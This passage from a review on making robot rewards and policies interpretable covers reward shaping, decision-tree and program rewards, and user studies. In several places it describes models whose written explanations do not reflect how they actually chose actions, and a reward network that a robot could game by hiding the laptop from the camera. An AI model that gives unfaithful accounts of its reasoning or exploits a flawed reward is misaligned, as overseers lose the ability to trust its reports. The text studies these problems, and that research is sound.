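The first part of the loss rewards text that matches the written plans in the training data, and the second rewards actions that match the recorded ones. The plan is an input when the model chooses its actions. But if the image is enough to predict the action, ignoring the plan doesn't increase the loss, and no term in the loss measures whether the plan and the actions agree.

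On familiar tasks, the model's plans were always correct, and most failures came from actions that didn't follow them. For example, the model might plan to pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues had the model propose several sequences of actions, simulated each one, and had a second model pick the one that best fitted the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 20% in unfamiliar conditions. The filter makes the robot more likely to do what it wrote, but it doesn't make the written plan the reason for the movement, since a model that never used the text could have proposed the same actions.

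*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if producing it improves the robot's performance, and *faithful* if it reflects how the policy chose the action. A strict test of faithfulness is to change only the reasoning text and see whether the action changes to match. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a car with faithful reasoning should turn right. For Joel's robot, we could replace "go around the laptop" with "go straight past it".

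Alpamayo is a family of driving models that write explanations. One study used 200 driving scenes to compare a version trained on annotated demonstrations with one that had further reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The further training improved sideways accuracy most reliably when the explanation also improved, but the driving often improved when the explanation was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. The quality of the text was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the driving, although this comparison alone can't show that the text had no influence.

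Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to check explanations for consistency. It checks that the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the car's path fits both the decision and the justification. Using the model's output as a reward made explanations 4% more faithful, by their measure, than those from an existing method that only aligns text with actions. It also made the policy respond 1.6 times as well to edited images of rare situations, such as a road with a fallen tree added or removed.

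They prove that a faithful policy must pass all these checks, but an unfaithful one can pass them too. A policy can choose its path from the image alone and still produce a perfectly consistent explanation for it. For example, Joel's robot could describe a careful detour around the laptop while following the arc it always follows, and nobody would notice the mismatch until somebody moved the laptop.

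### Network size and the imitation objective

A defender of imitation can reply that these problems are not unique to imitation. A reward network with billions of weights would be just as hard to interpret, and researchers would need the same probes and autoencoders to study it. Such a network can also depend on the wrong cue, as the experiments on learned rewards showed.

The reply is correct about size, but size is only part of the difficulty. The rule $y = aL + b$ has two weights, and anyone can read them. If $a = 0$, Joel knows without running a test that the policy won't adjust the mug's position for the laptop. Small decision trees and programs have the same advantage. But if $a = 1$ and $b = 30$, the weights wouldn't be enough for Joel to settle trade-offs such as the one between the laptop and the vase, because nothing in the training required the rule to include what people would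 have given up.

A large reward network's workings are hard to follow, but its output is meant to measure how much a user values a trajectory, so an engineer can give it two deliveries that differ only in clearance and compare the scores. A cloned policy can also score trajectories by the probability it assigns them, but that probability doesn't measure how much the user values them. If every recording has 70 cm of clearance, a path with 60 cm gets a low probability whether or not Joel would mind it.

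Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning doesn't by itself reveal why a policy acts as it does. Alpamayo's further training improved its driving without reliably improving its explanations. Rewards for a good path, like the imitation loss, don't specify the reason for taking it. The training data also matter. π0.5 learned by imitation on both DROID and LIBERO, but a larger share of its features were general after fine-tuning on DROID.

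## Are learned rewards, decision trees and programs easier to explain?

If a robot's reward is a weighted sum of a few named features, the user's whole preference fits on one line. With Marta's weights from earlier, that line is

$$R = 2 \times \text{speed} + 1 \times \text{clearance}$$

Joel can see within seconds that this robot will give up clearance to save time. He can swap the two numbers, and the robot will plan new routes in every room it has a map of.

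Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a general reason to expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. A passenger going to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict where the driver will end up, but not which turns the driver will take. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow, because robots' policies will become more complex much faster than people's goals. Inspecting the reward also helps to locate a fault, because watching a robot behave badly doesn't reveal whether its reward is wrong or whether training failed to find a good policy for that reward.

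Even two weights can be misleading, because they depend on the units. Joel's weights were 1 for speed and 2 for clearance, with clearance measured in units of 50 cm. If the designers had used centimetres instead, the clearance weight would have been 0.04. The robot would have behaved the same, but speed would have seemed to matter 25 times as much as clearance.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

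A more serious objection concerns rewards that score each step. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that designers can change such a reward a great deal without changing the best policy. They choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward $r(s, a, s')$ with

$$r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. Designers use it to speed up training, for example by rewarding each step towards the goal.

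Suppose a robot moves from a start to a middle point and then to a goal. The first step pays 0 and the second pays 1. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let $\Phi$ be 5 at the middle and 0 elsewhere. The first step now pays $0 + 5 - 0 = 5$, and the second pays $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$. The total is still 1, because the robot loses on leaving the middle whatever it gained on arriving there. ($\Phi$ has to be zero wherever the task ends, so a robot that finishes at the middle must also give back the 5.)

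Anyone reading the rewards 5 and −4 would conclude that the robot seeks the middle and avoids the goal, but it still heads for the goal as before. If the middle point is beside Joel's laptop, he might therefore cut the 5 to 0. Delivering the coffee would then score −4 in total, so the robot would score higher by leaving the mug where it was.

Joel's answers about whole deliveries can't rule out the shaped reward if all the deliveries begin in the same place. Shaping then changes their totals by the same amount, so both rewards predict the same answers.

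#### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose searching for the simplest equivalent reward and showing it to the user. Their method adjusts $\Phi$ to minimise, for example, the average size of the rewards or of the jumps between successive rewards. Suppose the robot in the example can also step back from the middle to the start, with an original reward of 0. The sizes of the three original rewards add up to 1. After shaping, the rewards are 5, −4 and −5, and their sizes add up to 14, so the search would return to the original rewards.

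In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, the method turned heavily shaped rewards back into something close to the original, even when the shaping was random. It did less well on rewards that algorithms had learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons. These remained hard to read in the grid, and in a task where a car has to climb a hill, they became clearly simpler but were still noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably shows real errors in the learned reward, which is useful to know before using it. They judged readability from their own plots, without testing other people.

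The simplified reward also describes only the ideal policy. Shaping can make training easier or harder, so two rewards with the same ideal policy may produce robots that behave differently.

Designers can avoid most of this problem by restricting the reward to a few features, such as speed and clearance, which leaves little room for hidden shaping. The problem returns if they add a feature such as "progress towards the goal".

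### What reward networks learn

A neural network reward has no named weights to read. Michaud and colleagues tested whether researchers could still work out what such networks had learned. They trained the networks directly on the correct rewards, which should be easier than learning from people's feedback.

In one task, a robot had to reach a goal square that could be in either of two corners. The correct rule gives 1 point when the robot covers the goal. A saliency map suggested that the reward network was using a different rule, so the researchers tested it on made-up scenes. It gave almost a full point to a scene with no goal, and about 0 to a scene with two goals and the robot on one of them. It had apparently learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, which in training happened only when the robot was covering the goal.

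A reward network for Joel could go wrong in a similar way. If it learned to give points when no laptop was visible near the mug, the robot could score well by holding the mug between the camera and the laptop.

But a wrong rule doesn't always produce wrong behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners, the network's outputs changed greatly, yet a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the correct reward. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the network relied mostly on the score display. Removing the display made its output noisy, but a policy trained on that output still performed fairly well. Policies trained on learned rewards can also fail badly, as the earlier experiments on reward misidentification showed. Inspecting a reward network can therefore reveal real errors without showing which ones will harm the policy.

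### Do people understand the rewards they see?

Understanding a robot's reward is different from knowing what the robot will do. *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis by Sanneman (2023), tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the robot's. A statistical analysis separated the measures into these two kinds of understanding.

To measure the first kind, researchers ask people to rank the features by importance. They then divide the number of pairwise orderings that the person and the robot share by the number that appear in either ranking. Suppose the robot ranks clearance first, then speed, then tilt, while Joel ranks clearance first, then tilt, then speed. They share two of the four orderings, so Joel scores 0.5.

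To measure the second kind, researchers ask people for the behaviour that they think the reward favours:

$$1 - \frac{R(\text{best}) - R(\text{chosen})}{R(\text{best}) - R(\text{worst})}$$

For a cautious user, the three routes through Joel's study were worth 2.1, 1.8 and 1.1. If Joel expects the robot to take the route worth 1.8, he scores $1 - 0.3/1.0 = 0.7$.

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared many ways of explaining a reward in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Showing them the reward directly worked at every level of complexity, but giving them full or nearly full information increased their workload. In complex cases, grouping related features reduced the workload and helped people understand the reward better than any other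 method except showing it directly.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) reports a later experiment that varied how much detail people saw. The researchers gave each square of a 5-by-5 grid a reward between −1 and 1, then merged the squares into one to eight coloured regions. Some groupings followed the rewards closely, while others were made without regard to them. Participants ranked features and drew the best path across the grid.

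The further the coloured map was from the true rewards, the worse the 45 people analysed did at ranking and at choosing a path. Across the two grids, the correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking, and −0.68 and −0.63 for choosing a path. More detailed maps increased workload significantly on only one grid. In a second experiment, with rewards for collecting coloured samples, more accurate maps still improved the rankings but not the paths. People who know a robot's rewards may still struggle to predict what it will do, especially if the display is complicated.

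These participants learned made-up rewards on a small grid. Joel would already know his own preferences and would only need to notice where the robot's differed, which may be easier.

### Rewards as trees and code

A learned reward can be a *decision tree* instead of a weighted sum or a network. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns such a tree from comparisons. Each branch tests one quantity against a threshold, such as whether the mug is at least 30 cm from the laptop. Each end point, or leaf, gives a fixed reward per time step.

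The algorithm uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each trajectory. It spreads that score evenly over the time steps and gives each leaf the average score of the steps that fall in it. It then makes the leaf split that most improves the fit, and repeats this up to a maximum tree size.

This procedure can rank the leaves correctly but give them the wrong values. Suppose a 20-step delivery that stays far from the laptop scores 1, and another 20-step delivery that spends ten steps near it scores −1. The procedure would assign about 0.017 per step to "far" and −0.05 to "near", but reproducing both scores exactly would require 0.05 and −0.15. Joel could trust the tree about which side of the threshold is better, but not by how much.

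Unlike the earlier weighted sum, a tree can also represent the fact that Joel stops caring about extra clearance beyond 30 cm. But a tree with only that threshold gives 5 cm the same reward as 29 cm. Adding more leaves would help, though the tree would take longer to read.

Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four standard simulated problems, using feedback from people and from programs. It learned well-matched rewards from fairly little feedback, but failed in some cases. They demonstrated the benefits for interpretability with case studies where they used the trees to look for faults.

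A language model can also write the reward as a program. *InterPReT* cites several projects that use language models in this way. For Joel, the program might compute

$$R = -2 \max(0,\, 30 - c) - t$$

where $c$ is the smallest clearance in centimetres and $t$ is the delivery time in seconds. Passing at 25 cm and taking 8 seconds scores −18, while keeping 30 cm away and taking 12 seconds scores −12, so the robot chooses the slower route. Joel can change the 30 to 40 himself.

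He still depends on parts of the system that the code doesn't show. If the camera software mistakes his closed laptop for a tray, $c$ will be wrong even if the formula is clear. Programmers may also add shaping terms to speed up training, and a user could easily mistake these for preferences.

Readable rewards can also perform worse, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) points out. It proposes leaving the reward in whatever form works best and explaining it after training.

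### Policies that people can read

Policies can take readable forms too. One approach, called *distillation*, is to train a neural network and then train a decision tree to copy it. VIPER, a method from 2018, does this with a version of DAgger in which the network is the expert and training gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

The user then reads the tree, but if the robot still runs the network, the tree may not match what the robot does. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) describes this as a critical flaw. A tree could match the network on 98% of time steps and still be wrong every time the mug is near the laptop, if those time steps make up the other 2%.

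The robot can run the tree itself, so the explanation is exact. But trees are hard to train with the usual methods for neural networks, because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the output but occasionally flips a decision. *Differentiable decision trees* replace each sharp test with a gradual one during training. Engineers then convert the result into an ordinary tree.

#### Testing four explanations of one policy

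Tambwekar and Gombolay studied how well 231 people could predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane motorway. The car's policy was a small decision tree that reached any action after at most three tests. Each participant saw the tree in one of four formats, all containing the same information: a diagram, a plain text description, a simplified text with better layout, or a program.

Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, both before and after seeing the explanation. After the explanation, people with the tree diagram got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the plain text. These differences are adjusted for each person's earlier score.

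But participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, so designers who rely on users' preferences can end up choosing an explanation that helps users less. The policy was also tiny and written by people, so the study tests how to present a readable policy, not whether training can produce one.

Merker and colleagues found a similar mismatch among the 12 people who taught a robot to carry a mug. Naming the uncertain goal produced the only demonstrations that helped on average, but just five participants preferred this method. Another five preferred to watch the robot's current behaviour first, and two preferred no guidance. After watching the robot, people often misjudged which goal it was neglecting. Gombolay's *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* cites earlier work in which people became worse at teaching a robot when they could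 only watch its attempts.

### Turning spoken feedback into trees

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) build decision trees from users' comments, without demonstrations. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing to serve a meal, then commented in their own words by speaking or typing.

A language model first relates each comment to the person's physical and psychological needs, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. It then writes a default setting, any exceptions and a reason for each. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when approaching from the side, because side approaches make the user feel unsafe. The model converts these rules into three trees, which control the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announces what it is doing.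 The system does all this ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults.

The researchers compared three ways of collecting the preferences. Participants took about 4 minutes on average to complete a questionnaire and about 6 to comment freely. In the third method, they compared pairs of robot settings. A full set would have needed 153 comparisons, but participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Participants found commenting much less demanding than comparing pairs, and less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire.

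The result is weaker evidence against reward learning than it may appear, because the comparison method went through every pair, whereas the methods described earlier choose more informative questions. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen questions would be too demanding for these users, but they didn't test this.

Two experts traced all 42 inferred rules and found each one correctly represented in the trees. Three occupational therapists judged that the trees generally matched what the users had asked for and avoided practical risks. The users mostly said that they understood the planned behaviour clearly and would be willing to use the robot. Nobody asked them to predict what the robot would do in a new situation, so the study measures how well they felt they understood it. The finished trees were also not run on a robot.

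These trees only choose among a few settings, such as low, medium and high speed, and separate software moves the robot. The rules are therefore short enough to check, but the robot must already be able to do the task at every setting.

### Instructions that shape what imitation learns

*InterPReT* provides the clearest evidence that imitation can produce a readable policy. A user gives demonstrations and instructions, such as "slow down before turns". A language model uses the instructions to write a small program that determines which measurements affect which commands. Ordinary imitation then sets the numbers in the program to match its actions to the demonstrations. The user also sees a plain-English summary.

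This can resolve an ambiguity that recordings alone leave. In the earlier example, the laptop never moved, so any rule $y = aL + b$ with $40a + b = 70$ fitted Joel's demonstrations, where $L$ was the laptop's position and $y$ was the mug's. If Joel says, "Keep a fixed distance from the laptop," the program can set $a = 1$, and the demonstrations then give $b = 30$.

In the study, 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated racing car. Half used *InterPReT*, while the other half gave only demonstrations to a standard neural network. Both groups' cars drove at about the same average speed on the training track, but the *InterPReT* group had provided 44% less demonstration data. The researchers then tested the cars in harder conditions.

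| Test | *InterPReT*'s advantage in average speed |
|---|---|
| New tracks | 8.1 |
| Difficult starting positions on the same track | 8.5 |
| Random errors added to the controls | 11.0 |

For comparison, the average speeds under normal conditions were 51.5 and 49.6. All three advantages were statistically significant, though not by much.

Both the instructions and the program's simple structure mattered. The cars did significantly worse when the language model wrote a program without instructions. They also did worse when the instructions were used only to choose the inputs to an ordinary neural network.

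Some participants used the summaries to make precise corrections. One summary used a variable called "border" to describe sharp corners, and the participant replied that the car should accelerate fully when "border" was below 0.4. The next version of the program included that rule, though the participant hadn't written any code.

The study provides less evidence that users could predict what the car would do. They correctly rated the *InterPReT* cars more highly on the familiar track, but the two groups' expectations for new tracks did not differ significantly, even though the *InterPReT* cars also drove better there. The developers conclude that users couldn't identify what made the policy work on new tracks. Both groups found their systems equally easy to use.

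*InterPReT* also shares a limitation of imitation learning, because its numbers come only from the demonstrations. If Marta says "wipe quickly" but demonstrates slowly because of the joystick, the robot will treat her slow speed as "quickly" and can't follow an instruction to go faster than she did. The tests gave the policy exact measurements of the track rather than camera images, so a household version would need software to find the laptop, the mug and the edge of the table.

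### Predicting and correcting the robot

These options give users different kinds of control, and each has a cost.

| Form | What a user can predict | What a user can correct | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of named features | Which of several known routes scores best | The weights | Preferences that the features don't cover |
| Reward tree or code | The same, including thresholds | Thresholds and values | Fine distinctions in a small tree; both need reliable measurements |
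| Reward network | Little beyond the cases somebody has tested | Its output, through more feedback | Readability |
| Tree distilled from a network | Actions, where the two agree | Nothing directly, unless the robot runs the tree | Exactness, or possibly performance |
| Small tree that the robot runs | The next action or setting | Tests and outcomes | Tasks too complex for a small tree |
| *InterPReT* program | Which measurements affect which commands | Structure, through instructions; numbers, through demonstrations | Direct use of camera images; going beyond the demonstrations |

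None of the user studies gave people both a reward and a policy for the same robot, so they can't show directly which is easier to understand. But to predict a route from a reward's weights, Joel has to compare the scores of the possible routes, as the robot's planner does, while with a small policy tree he only has to follow the branches.

A learned reward is easier to correct than a policy tree that outputs steering commands. If Joel raises the required clearance from 30 to 40 cm, a planner can apply the change in every room, but the same change could affect many branches of the tree. A tree that only chooses settings avoids this problem, because "distance: high" can be a single entry.

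Every readable form also depends on someone choosing the right quantities to include. Bobu and colleagues conclude in their review that more structure helps robots represent what people care about, but always requires more human effort. Language models can reduce that effort by proposing features, as in *InterPReT*, although Joel still has to notice if a feature is missing.

Engineers could use a readable tree to choose the clearance and a large policy, such as a VLA, to move the arm. Joel could then check the rule without understanding the network. But the LIBERO-PeRM results suggest that, without suitable training, the VLA often wouldn't keep to that clearance. It might carry the mug much closer to his laptop than the 30 cm the tree had chosen.
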